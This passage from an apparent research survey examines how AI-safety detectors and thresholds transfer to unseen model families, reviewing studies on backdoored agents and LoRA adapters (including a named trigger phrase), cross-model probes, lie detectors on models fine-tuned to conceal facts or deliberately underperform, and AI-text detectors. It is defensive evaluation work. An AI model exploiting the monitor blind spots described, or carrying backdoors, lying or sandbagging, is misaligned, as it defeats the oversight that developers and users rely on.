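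Grouping models by developer misses some of these links. *TokenPrint* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a model's origins, sorts its models into 11 lineage groups rather than 9 developer families. It separates Qwen's mathematics models from the main Qwen line and puts DeepSeek's R1 models into groups of their own. But several R1 models inherit Qwen's weights, so separate groups are not enough for a held-out test. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) also describes merged models, which are made by averaging the weights of several parents. A cautious rule is to remove a model from the training side if any of its parents or teachers belongs to the held-out family, or if it is a parent or teacher of a held-out model.

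Holding out one model is a much weaker test than holding out its whole family. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, hold out each of six models in turn, but three of the six are Qwen models, so holding out one Qwen model still leaves two others in training. For this reason, they report tests on outside families separately. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), a method for predicting how best to attack an AI agent beat a simple baseline when it could use results from the same model family, but did worse than the baseline when it could not.

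Family may not be the right way to group models for this test. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) reports that the training a model gets after pretraining affects its behavior in conversations with other models more than its family does. Researchers should therefore record how each model was trained as well as where its weights came from.

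A second kind of leak comes from choosing settings on the held-out family, for instance by trying 30 layers and reporting the one that works best there. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* calls this oracle selection. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the gains that specialised training methods had shown on one image benchmark disappeared when researchers stopped using the test data to choose settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that the leak shrinks if the same settings have to serve several test groups, but it is better not to use the test groups at all.

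A test that reuses prompt templates from calibration can also miss false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold for a text-similarity detector so that none of 192 benign replies from either of two models raised an alarm. The threshold again gave no false alarms in an evaluation whose benign requests used the same templates for calibration and testing. With new templates and new source formats, the detector flagged 8% of one model's benign replies and 36% of the other's. The templates and formats changed together, so their effects can't be separated. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which tests detectors of web attacks, avoids a similar overlap in one of its datasets by keeping all attacks with the same payload, the harmful content of the request, in the same split.

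Some detectors in the same study are pretrained language models whose providers do not fully document the training data, so even a held-out attack family may not be new to them. A language model that judges other models' answers has the same problem, because it may have trained on text from the held-out family.

Finally, some researchers take the threshold from the held-out family's own test scores, as they usually do when reporting "TPR at 1% FPR". *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026), a study of detecting when a speaker has finished, calls a threshold chosen on the test language "an optimistic in-sample ceiling". *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) applies one transferred threshold to fake speech in 66 languages, because separate thresholds would need labelled data from each language. Results from both kinds of threshold are useful, but they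 measure different things, as *SAC-Copula* (2026), a paper on watermarks in AI-written text, rightly insists.

### Threshold loss and ranking loss

For each held-out family, researchers should report the AUROC, the realised FPR beside its budget, the TPR and J at the frozen threshold, and the highest J any threshold could reach on that family. They should also report how many cases received no score. In *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026), a comparison of detectors of AI-generated music, the best detector failed to score 17 of 579 recordings. Its FPR was 2.9% with those recordings excluded and 13.5% with each counted as an error.

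The two values of J make it possible to split a drop in performance into two parts:

ranking loss = best J on the old families − best J on the new family

threshold loss = best J on the new family − J at the frozen threshold

Ranking loss measures how much worse the scores separate positives from benign cases on the new family. Threshold loss measures how much performance is lost because the old threshold is not the best one for the new family. If the old threshold was the Youden threshold, the two losses add up to the total fall in J.

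The table applies this to the running example, with a Youden threshold of 1 and a 1% threshold of 2.33. In the last row, the benign scores are unchanged but the mean score for positives has fallen from 2 to 1.

| New family | AUROC | FPR and TPR at 1 | J at 1 | Best J | FPR and TPR at 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores as before | 0.92 | 16%, 84% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1%, 37% |
| All scores 1 point higher | 0.92 | 50%, 98% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 9%, 75% |
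| All scores 1 point lower | 0.92 | 2%, 50% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.04%, 9% |
| Classes closer together | 0.76 | 16%, 50% | 0.34 | 0.38 | 1%, 9% |

If all scores are 1 point higher, the threshold loss is about 0.2 and the ranking loss is zero, so moving the threshold from 1 to 2 would restore the original performance. If the classes are instead closer together, the ranking loss is 0.30 and the threshold loss is only 0.04, so the detector would be much worse than before even with the best threshold.

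The last two rows have the same TPR of 9% at the 1% threshold, but for different reasons. When all scores are lower, the FPR is far below the 1% budget, so the developer could recover a TPR of 37% by lowering the threshold. When the classes are closer, the FPR is already 1%, so lowering the threshold would exceed the budget. Telling the two situations apart by FPR alone takes a fairly large sample. With 100 benign cases, a classifier with an FPR of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms.

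J can also mislead for a threshold set to a false-positive budget. When all scores are 1 point higher, J at the 1% threshold rises from 0.36 to 0.66, even though the detector raises nine times as many false alarms as the developer intended. For such a threshold, it makes more sense to check the FPR first, then compare the TPR with the best TPR achievable on that family within the budget.

The best J comes from a threshold chosen on the new family's own data. Levis and colleagues found that this inflates results in small samples, which makes the threshold loss look too large. In Leeflang and colleagues' simulations with 200 cases, the bias in J was about 0.04, so a threshold loss of that size could be due to chance. Cross-fitting the best threshold within the new family removes most of the bias.

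Researchers who detect fake speech have used a similar split for years. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) distinguishes discrimination loss, which remains even at the ideal threshold, from calibration loss, which is added by using a worse threshold. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), a public challenge for such detectors, measures weighted error at a threshold fixed in advance and at the best threshold for the test data. *QBFF* (2026) interprets the gap between the two results as the additional weighted error from using the fixed threshold, and *SpAArSIST* (2026) includes the gap in its reliability score.

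A poor result at a fixed threshold is hard to interpret without the cost at the best threshold. In *WeDefense* (2026), recalibrating one detector on the challenge's development data lowered its cost at the fixed threshold to 0.047 on that data, but the cost on the evaluation data was 0.224. Readers can't tell from these two numbers alone whether the threshold was wrong or the detector was worse at recognising the new fakes.

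### Why the number of families matters more than the number of prompts

Testing a threshold on a single held-out family gives little idea of how it will perform on the next one, however many prompts the test uses. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, a study of predicting recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage, concludes that the result can depend heavily on which dataset the researchers hold out.

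Suppose that a threshold has an average FPR of 5% across all model families, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between families. A researcher tests four families on 1,000 benign prompts each. If the 4,000 results were independent, the standard error of the average FPR would be 0.3 percentage points. In fact it is about 2 points, because results from the same family tend to resemble each other. Anglin gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

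design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

where B is the number of cases per family and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between families. Here ρ is about 0.034 and the design effect is about 35, so the 4,000 results contain as much information as roughly 115 independent ones.

Cutting the number of prompts per family from 1,000 to 100 would raise the standard error only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. Testing 16 families on 100 prompts each would lower it to 1.1 points and use fewer than half as many prompts in total as the original test.

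A confidence interval for unseen families should therefore come from resampling whole families. The researcher draws four families at random with replacement, keeps all the cases from each, recalculates the average and repeats this thousands of times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples groups of related results for the same reason. Resampling individual prompts only measures how much the result would vary with new prompts for the same four families. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) states that its intervals do not cover variation across models or model versions.

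Even resampling whole families gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few families. With four, almost a third of the resamples leave out the worst one. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, 95% intervals from this method contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. Intervals that also allowed for the small number of people did better. For four families, the usual allowance is to multiply the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96. An average FPR of 5% would then have an interval from 0 to about 11%.

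The uncertainty is just as large if each family gets a simple verdict. Suppose that the threshold meets the success criterion on four families out of four. The textbook formula, which relies on a normal approximation, gives an interval from 100% to 100%, and so does resampling. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that both methods are unreliable for small samples. An exact 95% interval takes as its lower limit the success rate p at which four successes out of four would have a probability of only 2.5%:

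p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.40

Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. The lower limit here is 51% for the Wilson interval and 48% for the Bayesian one. Under all three methods, four successes are compatible with a threshold that fails on about half of new families. The exact interval's lower limit would exceed 90% only after 36 successes out of 36.

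All these calculations treat the tested families as a random sample of those the detector will be used on. This assumption is doubtful because researchers who need activations mostly have to test models with public weights, and the next model may be of a different kind. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict heart disease, warns that leaving out one medical centre at a time does not guarantee good results in settings that the data do not represent.

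### Reporting the worst family

The average FPR across families can be low even if the threshold fails on one of them. If the 1% threshold in the running example still gives an FPR of 1% on three families, but all scores are 1 point higher on a fourth, the average FPR is 3%, while the developer of the fourth model will see an FPR of 9%.

Oh found larger differences between sources of music. For each detector, Oh chose the threshold with the highest TPR at an FPR of at most 5% on calibration data, then froze it. On the test data, the detector from the streaming company Deezer had an FPR of 7% overall, 2% on recordings from a public music archive and 21% on human-made music from the web. Its TPR was 62% overall, 97% on songs from one group of AI generators and 33% on songs from another. These differences appeared even though the calibration data contained music from every one of these sources.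 The 21% is fairly uncertain, because the whole benchmark has only 73 recordings of human-made music from the web.

Someone who monitors many model families at once may care most about the average result, with each family weighted by its traffic, but someone about to use the detector on one new family needs the worst result to see how badly it could perform. *ASVspoof 2019* (2021) reports a detector's result on the attack it handles worst, for reference, beside its pooled result, and it makes sense to do the same for model families. When there are only a handful of families, there is little reason not to report the result for each one.

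A new model family can do worse than the worst one tested so far. If a fifth family comes from the same population as the first four, the probability of this is one in five. The worst family may also look bad partly by chance. If four families all have a true FPR of 5% and each is tested on 200 benign cases, the highest of the four measured FPRs will be about 6.6% on average. Each family's result therefore needs its own confidence interval, which extra prompts would narrow.

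## Detectors that watch a model: results on unseen model families

A lie detector or backdoor detector scores the subject model's activations, answers or actions, so a new model can change the scores of both benign and positive cases. A filter that reads only users' requests can work much the same way for a new model as for an old one.

Adjusting the threshold is not enough to carry a probe over to a new model, because the numbers in one model's activations do not correspond to those in another's. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations of the same length. Probes trained on one model to recognise unsafe answers had an average AUROC of 0.50 on the other, which is chance level, so a different threshold would not have helped.

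Some researchers reuse both the detector and its threshold value on the new model, some reuse only the detector, and some reuse only the threshold rule.

### Backdoored agents on six language models

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tried to detect backdoored AI agents from logs of their actions. The agents ran on six models from five companies, including GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about 100 benign and 100 backdoored logs for each model. Sanna turned each log into 51 numbers, such as the average time per step, the number of files read and the variety of tools used. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, classified each log from these numbers.

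Sanna trained one forest per model on 160 logs and applied each forest, with its built-in cut-off unchanged, to all six models. Accuracy averaged 92.7% on the model that supplied the training logs and 49.2% on the other five. Half of the logs were benign, so guessing would score 50%. The best result on a different model was 54%, for a detector trained on GPT-OSS and tested on GPT-5.1, both from OpenAI.

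Sanna lists AUROC among the metrics but gives no values for it, which makes it hard to tell a ranking failure from a threshold failure. The results are close enough to 50% to hint at a threshold failure. If the detectors had guessed at random on 40 test logs, the best of the 30 cross-model pairs would typically have scored about 66%. A detector that flags nearly all of a new model's logs, or nearly none, scores close to 50% every time, even if its ranking is intact. This is only a hint, because 54% is not a possible score on 40 logs, so the test sets or the averaging must differ from the paper's description.

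Sanna simulated the backdoors by either adding three to five malicious examples to the agent's instructions or replacing its tools with versions that secretly copied data. Real attackers would probably hide better, so 92.7% may be too optimistic even for a familiar model. The simulation does not explain the drop on other models, because all six received the same two kinds of attack, which should have made it easier for a detector to carry over.

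Sanna attributes the drop mainly to timing. Five of the ten timing features varied strongly between models, while none of the 15 features describing the order of actions did. However, the models ran on different companies' servers, and Sanna acknowledges that the timings may partly reflect hardware and network load. A feature can also vary between models without the detector relying on it. Sanna does not report retraining the detectors without the timing features, which would test the explanation directly.

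Sanna proposes training one detector on logs from all six models and adding the model's name as a 52nd feature. This raised accuracy to 90.6%, but the same detector without the name reached 89.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra training data. The difference is about two of the 240 test logs. More importantly, neither figure measures accuracy on an unseen model, because the training data included logs from all six. Sanna acknowledges that the method cannot protect a new model until someone has collected logs from it, and recommends collecting at least 100.

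### Probes that use angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to give activations from different models common coordinates. Their probe ignores the raw numbers in an activation and uses its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The method has six steps:

1. Choose k anchor prompts and use the same ones for every model. The safety experiments use 600.
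2. Run the anchors through the first model. For each anchor aᵢ, join the activations from all layers at the end of the prompt into one long list, g(aᵢ).
3. For a new case x, build g(x) from all layers in the same way and compute its angle to each anchor:

   rᵢ(x) = arccos[g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|)]

4. Train a linear probe on these k angles, using labelled cases from the first model.
5. Freeze the probe, including the means and standard deviations that it uses to rescale the angles.
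6. Run the anchors through the second model once, compute the angles there and apply the frozen probe.

The last step needs no labels from the second model. The two models' activations can have different lengths, because the probe always receives k angles. If one model's activations were an exact copy of the other's, only rotated and enlarged, every angle would be the same and the probe would work equally well on both. Real models are at best roughly like this, so the method has to be tested on them.

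In the safety experiments, six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets. Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained as a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The probe's task was to predict this label from the model's activations for the answer, averaging the angles over the answer's tokens.

| Probe | BeaverTails AUROC | BeaverTails TPR at 10% FPR | Toxic-chat AUROC | Toxic-chat TPR at 10% FPR |
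|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same model | 0.965 | 86.0% | 0.886 | 68.6% |
| Angles, same model | 0.949 | 82.0% | 0.875 | 65.9% |
| Angles, trained on another model | 0.811 | 55.4% | 0.816 | 47.7% |
| Angles, trained on the most promising other model | 0.864 | 63.5% | 0.836 | 53.0% |

For the last row, Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that did best on the other models they had labels for. They call this step calibration, although it does not set a threshold.

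Angle probes perform almost as well as ordinary ones when the model stays the same, and they transfer far better to other models. But AUROC overstates how well the transferred probes would work in use. On BeaverTails, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.811, while the share of unsafe answers caught at a 10% FPR fell from 82.0% to 55.4%.

Even the 55.4% figure depends on a well-placed threshold. Bakker and Louizos carried over the probe and its scaling, but they don't describe setting a threshold on one model and applying it to another. In their mathematics experiments, they split tied scores to make the FPR exactly 10%. The 10% threshold therefore almost certainly came from each new model's own test scores. A threshold from the first model could have produced a very different FPR on the new model.

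There is some reason to expect that a threshold chosen on one model would need to change for another. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, its AUROC on BeaverTails averaged only 0.58 across other models. Rescaling the angles with the mean and standard deviation of the new model's own anchors raised it to 0.77, which means that the angles had shifted or spread differently. The same correction changed the linear probe's AUROC by only about one percentage point, but a linear probe's threshold could still fail. Changing the means adds the same constant to all of the probe's scores, which leaves the ranking and therefore the AUROC unchanged but moves every score relative to a fixed threshold.

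Bakker and Louizos then tested the probes on three models from families they had not used to train or choose the probes. The table compares these probes with ones trained on each new model.

| New model | BeaverTails AUROC, transferred | BeaverTails AUROC, trained on it | Toxic-chat AUROC, transferred | Toxic-chat AUROC, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
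| Gemma-3-12B | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The BeaverTails results are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' answers were unsafe, or roughly two to ten answers in a test set of 200. The Toxic-chat results deserve more weight because they are based on about 20 unsafe answers. On that dataset, the transferred detector nearly matched a purpose-built probe for OLMo, but not for Gemma.

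The outcome also depended on the task. Probes that identify the correct answer to a trivia question had an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94 on the three new models, at least as good as on the original six. Probes that predict whether a mathematics solution will be correct had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.79. The angles contained the information, but the transferred probe weighted them wrongly, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

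Among the original six models, probes transferred only slightly better within a family than between families, with average AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.81 on the safety tasks. The direction of transfer mattered more. The probe trained on Mistral averaged 0.66 on other models, while probes from other models averaged 0.84 on Mistral. Probes also transferred poorly to weak models. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters worked almost perfectly on one with 70 billion, but a probe trained on the larger model performed close to chance on the smaller one.

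Bakker and Louizos tried to predict these failures without labels by measuring how similarly two models arrange the anchors. This similarity had a correlation of only 0.15 with the transferred AUROC, so a developer would still need some labelled cases from the new model to find out whether the probe works on it.

Angle probes seem more dependable when a developer only updates an existing model. Bakker and Louizos trained two Qwen2.5 models further to refuse harmful requests and reused the old probes for recognising unsafe prompts. AUROC fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.10 for ordinary probes and by at most about 0.04 for angle probes.

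### Two threshold values that carried over

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) reused a threshold value from Qwen on Llama. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that people download and add to a language model. Lelle's adapters turned a model into a filter that labels prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack an AI application. The backdoored adapters also labelled an attack as benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard.

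The detector puts each of 20 short phrases in front of 60 attack prompts and records how often the adapter labels the prompts benign. The trigger is not among the phrases. The score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average rate over all phrases. A clean adapter's labels should change little from phrase to phrase, so its score should be close to zero.

Lelle set the threshold at 0.025, the highest score among four clean adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that threshold, the detector flagged all 30 backdoored adapters for the same model. The same detector and threshold correctly classified four adapters for Llama 3.2 1B. The clean one scored 0.012 and the three backdoored ones scored 0.17, 0.59 and 0.60. The threshold also worked on one clean and six backdoored adapters for a larger Qwen model.

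The wide gap between the clean and backdoored scores is encouraging, but a single clean Llama adapter gives almost no information about the FPR. Even for new adapters of the original Qwen model, a threshold set at the highest of four clean scores has an expected FPR of one in five. The Llama adapters also shared the Qwen adapters' task and trigger, and five of the 20 phrases cited other RFC documents. Without those five phrases, and with the threshold reset, the detector caught only 25 of the 30 backdoored Qwen adapters. With a trigger made of quite different words, the score failed entirely when no phrase resembled it.

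A second detector in the same paper did much worse. It measures how unevenly the weight changes are spread across the parts of the network, without running the adapter. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on the small Qwen model to about 0.65 on a larger model in the same family, because the random starting point of training affected the measurement more than the backdoor did. The larger model's scores were also about 40% lower overall, so the old threshold would have flagged none of its adapters.

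The same detector's threshold also failed to carry over between adapters of different rank, a setting that limits how complex an adapter's weight changes can be. Lelle set a threshold on rank-16 adapters and tested it on rank-8 and rank-32 adapters for the same model. The AUROC was 1.00 at every rank, so the detector's scores still separated backdoored from clean adapters within each rank. But the threshold caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

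*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed threshold on far more models. It looks for backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For example, a backdoored model might report a dog in any photo that contains a hidden mark. Guo and colleagues argue that the training that creates such a backdoor also makes the model more likely to mention dogs in general, and that this tendency shows when the model cannot see the image well.

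Their detector asks the model to describe 100 ordinary photos in two ways. The first exaggerates the effect of a noisy image. For each possible next word, it doubles the logit (the raw number behind the word's probability) computed from a noisy copy of the photo and subtracts the logit computed from the clear one. The second suppresses such invented content. The detector collects the words that appear only in the first set of descriptions and computes

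score = share of the most common word − share of the second most common word

If "dog" makes up 6% of the collected words and the next word 2%, the score is 0.04.

Guo and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.023 because it gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of LLaVA-NeXT models with one type of backdoor. They then froze the detector and threshold and tested them on LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL with six types of backdoor, using 24 clean and 24 backdoored models in each test. Average accuracy was 94% on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL and 92% on InternVL2.5. On all three, accuracy stayed high over a range of thresholds around 0.023.

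The FPR is less certain. The reported precision and recall imply that the detector flagged one of 24 clean LLaVA-NeXT models and two of 24 in each of the other families. These counts are the same for all six backdoors, which suggests that every test used the same clean models. Two false alarms in 24 are compatible with an FPR from 1% to 27%, and the clean models in each family all come from a single release. Guo and colleagues also report experiments with the detector's other settings on Qwen3-VL, so that family may have influenced those settings, though it did not influence the threshold.

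The paper also compares five older detectors, with thresholds set in the same way. With the type of backdoor used to set the thresholds, all five were 90% to 94% accurate on the two new families, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL. With other backdoors, several of them failed, both on the new families and on LLaVA-NeXT. For one unfamiliar backdoor, one detector was 52% accurate on LLaVA-NeXT, 48% on InternVL2.5 and 44% on Qwen3-VL. In this comparison, a new type of backdoor reduced accuracy much more than a new model family did.

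### Lie detectors refitted for each model

For each subject model, Cooney and colleagues refitted the detectors and set the threshold so that 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca's ordinary instructions raised an alarm. They therefore didn't test whether the weights or threshold value from one model would work on another.

Their first test covered 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model could answer correctly and told it either to be honest or to lie, using 64 different prompts for each. They compared four detectors:

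- the Apollo probe, whose published threshold they had found to rest on token scores
- the Did-You-Lie probe, trained on conversations that include a follow-up question about whether the model lied
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions
- another language model that reads the subject model's written reasoning.

All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is good evidence that the recipe can be reused across a wide range of models, at least for lies that models are instructed to tell. Such lies are easy to elicit from a new model, so refitting is practical.

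Lies that a model learned to tell in training are a harder test. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 models that each concealed something. One treated the user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. The models' written reasoning showed that they had the correct information, but their answers denied it.

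The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a median balanced accuracy of 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

This test changed the kind of lie, the questions and the fine-tuning, but not the model family, since the fine-tuned models were also Qwen models. The result still matters for new families because it shows how a detector can fail even after a developer refits it and reapplies the threshold rule.

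The medians allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall was threshold loss, meaning the part that a better threshold would recover. This is an estimate and not a finding of the study. In terms of Youden's index, performance fell from 0.70 to 0.04. For any ROC curve with an AUROC of 0.75, the best possible J is at least

1 − √(2 × (1 − 0.75)) = 0.29

If the ROC curve is concave, the best J is also at most 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.50. If the scores for the two classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, the best J is 0.37. The threshold loss is therefore probably between 0.25 and 0.46, with a central estimate of 0.33, which is half of the total fall of 0.66. This calculation assumes that the median AUROC and the median balanced accuracy come from the same model, which may not be true.

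For a developer who cannot accept many more false alarms, a better threshold would recover little of the lost performance, because almost all of the damage comes from the poorer ranking. With the two bell curves, the threshold that maximises J has an FPR of about 32%. At an FPR of exactly 1%, the probe would catch only about 9% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, which is close to the 0.52 that Cooney and colleagues observed. The rule may therefore have kept the FPR near its limit while the probe missed most lies.

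### What separates the successes from the failures

The threshold values that carried over belong to scores that have a natural zero.

| Score | What it is made from | Scores of clean models | Did the threshold value carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle's phrase test | Rates of wrong answers | 0.015 on Qwen, 0.012 on Llama | Yes, on four Llama adapters |
| HalluProbe | Shares of words | Mostly below 0.023 in all three families | Yes, on two new families |
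| Lelle's weight test | Sizes of weight changes | About 40% lower on the larger Qwen model | No |
| Sanna's agent logs | Times, data sizes and counts | Varied between models | No |
| Bakker and Louizos's probe | Weighted angles to anchors | Not reported | Not tested |

An irrelevant phrase should not affect a clean adapter, whichever model it belongs to, and a clean vision-language model should not keep hallucinating the same object. The benign scores therefore stay near zero for reasons largely unrelated to the model family. A probe's benign scores and the number of seconds an agent takes per step have no similar fixed baseline.

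The two successful detectors, from Lelle and from Guo and colleagues, also send the same phrases or photos to every model, so the inputs cannot change along with the model. A detector that monitors live use cannot control its inputs. It also has to judge single answers or sessions, whereas these two detectors judge whole models and can average over many answers before applying a threshold.

Detectors that use behaviour rather than activations or weights can still fail on new model families, as Sanna's did. Detectors can also fail on new models within the same family, as Lelle's weight test did. The successes depended on the attack. Lelle's phrases worked on Llama partly because the trigger was the same, and the older detectors that Guo and colleagues tested worked on new families but not on new backdoors.

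This explanation fits the results, but it is based on a handful of studies, and the two successes include clean models from only three unseen families. None of the studies shows a fixed threshold working on an unseen family for a detector that judges individual answers. Bakker and Louizos already have probe scores for nine models on the safety tasks, so to test this they would only need to set the 10% threshold on one model, apply it unchanged to the others and report the realised FPRs.

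## Detectors of AI-written text: results on unseen text generators

The benign cases for a detector of AI-written text are texts written by people. A new language model can therefore change the detector's TPR but not its FPR, as long as the detector, its threshold and the kind of human writing stay the same.

In the running example, the TPR at the 1% threshold falls from 37% to 9% when a new generator's texts have a mean score of 1 instead of 2. Resetting the threshold on human texts would not recover the lost detections, because human scores have not changed.

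A Youden threshold also depends on the generators, because Youden's J includes the TPR. Choosing the threshold again for the new generator would lower it from 1 to 0.5 and raise the FPR from 16% to 31%. The developer's choice of generators therefore affects how many people face a false accusation.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that the TPR of detectors of AI-generated images fell by roughly 16% to 36% between early 2023 and late 2025, while the FPR stayed within a narrow range. Detection rates can also differ widely between generators at a single threshold. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, a detector with a threshold calibrated on human writing flagged 1.3% of human passages and all 58 passages by Gemma 4, but only 9 of 27 by KazLLM.

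The FPR does change when the human writing is different. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of 2,000 human texts. On another benchmark, the same thresholds gave FPRs from 3.9% to 30.2%. Stowe and Patil found similar differences between school essays, short stories and posts by X users. Human writing also changes over the years. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a supervised detector labelled 2.3% of sentences in human-written abstracts from 2010 as AI-written, but 15.1% of sentences in those from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

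Text length affects error rates because many scores are averages over the words of a text, and averages over fewer words vary more. A threshold with an FPR of 1% on 400-word human texts would have an FPR of about 12% on 100-word ones if only this variation changed. The average score of human texts can also change with length. For the score in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a threshold set on long texts is too strict for short ones, so it misses AI text instead of raising false alarms.

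### Tuned and fixed thresholds on four generators

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) with an older open-source detector trained on GPT-2 text. They collected 1,992 human passages in six genres: news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. For each human passage, four generators each wrote one of similar content and length.

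The researchers first gave each detector a Youden threshold for each genre, chosen on the same passages used to measure its errors. The thresholds seem to differ by generator as well, because GPTZero's reported FPR of 2.38% on product reviews doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 200 human reviews. It does match 19 of 800, which is the 200 reviews counted once for each of four generators. With this tuning, Pangram missed at most 2% of AI passages for any genre and generator, Originality.ai at most 4.5% and GPTZero at most 7%. These figures show what well-placed thresholds could achieve, but nobody could choose a threshold this way for a text of unknown origin.

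The average Youden thresholds also varied greatly by genre. Pangram's ran from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, which hardly matters because nearly all its scores lie close to 0 or 1. For Originality.ai, the range from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés matters a good deal, as its results at fixed thresholds show:

| Detector and threshold | FPR | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
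|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 0.5 | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero, 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai, 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 37% | 19% | 2.7% |
| Originality.ai, set for 1% FPR | 1.0% | 3.6% | 14% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| Originality.ai, set for 5% FPR | 4.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai catches 97% of Gemini's text but only 63% of Opus 4's. The detector still separates Opus 4's passages from human ones well, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every genre, but it gives many of them low scores. On novels, Gemini's passages scored 0.97 higher than human ones on average, while Opus 4's scored only 0.42 higher. Much of the loss therefore comes from the choice of threshold, and a user who can tolerate an FPR of 5% can avoid nearly all of it by lowering the threshold.

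Jabarian and Imas recommend comparing detectors at the same false-positive budget, which they call a policy cap. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any generator's passages, Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero's false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, probably because all its false alarms have the highest possible score, in which case it can meet the cap only by flagging nothing.

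The old open-source detector missed over 99% of AI passages when its false positive rate was capped at 1%. In most genres, it ranked AI text above human text little better than chance, so no threshold could have made it useful there.

Jabarian and Imas set these thresholds on the same human passages, so the caps do not test whether a threshold carries over. Their strictest cap, 0.01%, is also too low to check with 1,992 passages, since one false alarm already gives a rate of 0.05%.

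Short passages were harder to classify. Jabarian and Imas separately examined about 160 human passages of under 50 words and their AI counterparts. The results by genre imply that GPTZero missed about 2% of the short passages by GPT-4.1, 14% of those by Opus 4 and 16% of those by Gemini. Pangram missed about 1% to 4%, depending on the generator. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this analysis because it did not score some short passages.

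### Successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic

A zero-shot detector is one that needs no training on labelled examples. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested the zero-shot detector Binoculars on four OpenAI models and four Anthropic models. Binoculars computes

B = log-perplexity of the text for model 1 / cross-perplexity

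where the log-perplexity measures how surprising model 1 finds the actual words, and the cross-perplexity (also on a log scale) measures how far the two models' predictions differ at the same places. AI text tends to have a low B, so a detector can use 1 − B as its score.

The table gives David's results for the OpenAI models. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Kind of text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
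|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.99, 62% | 0.88, 0% | 0.93, 0% | 0.80, 0% |
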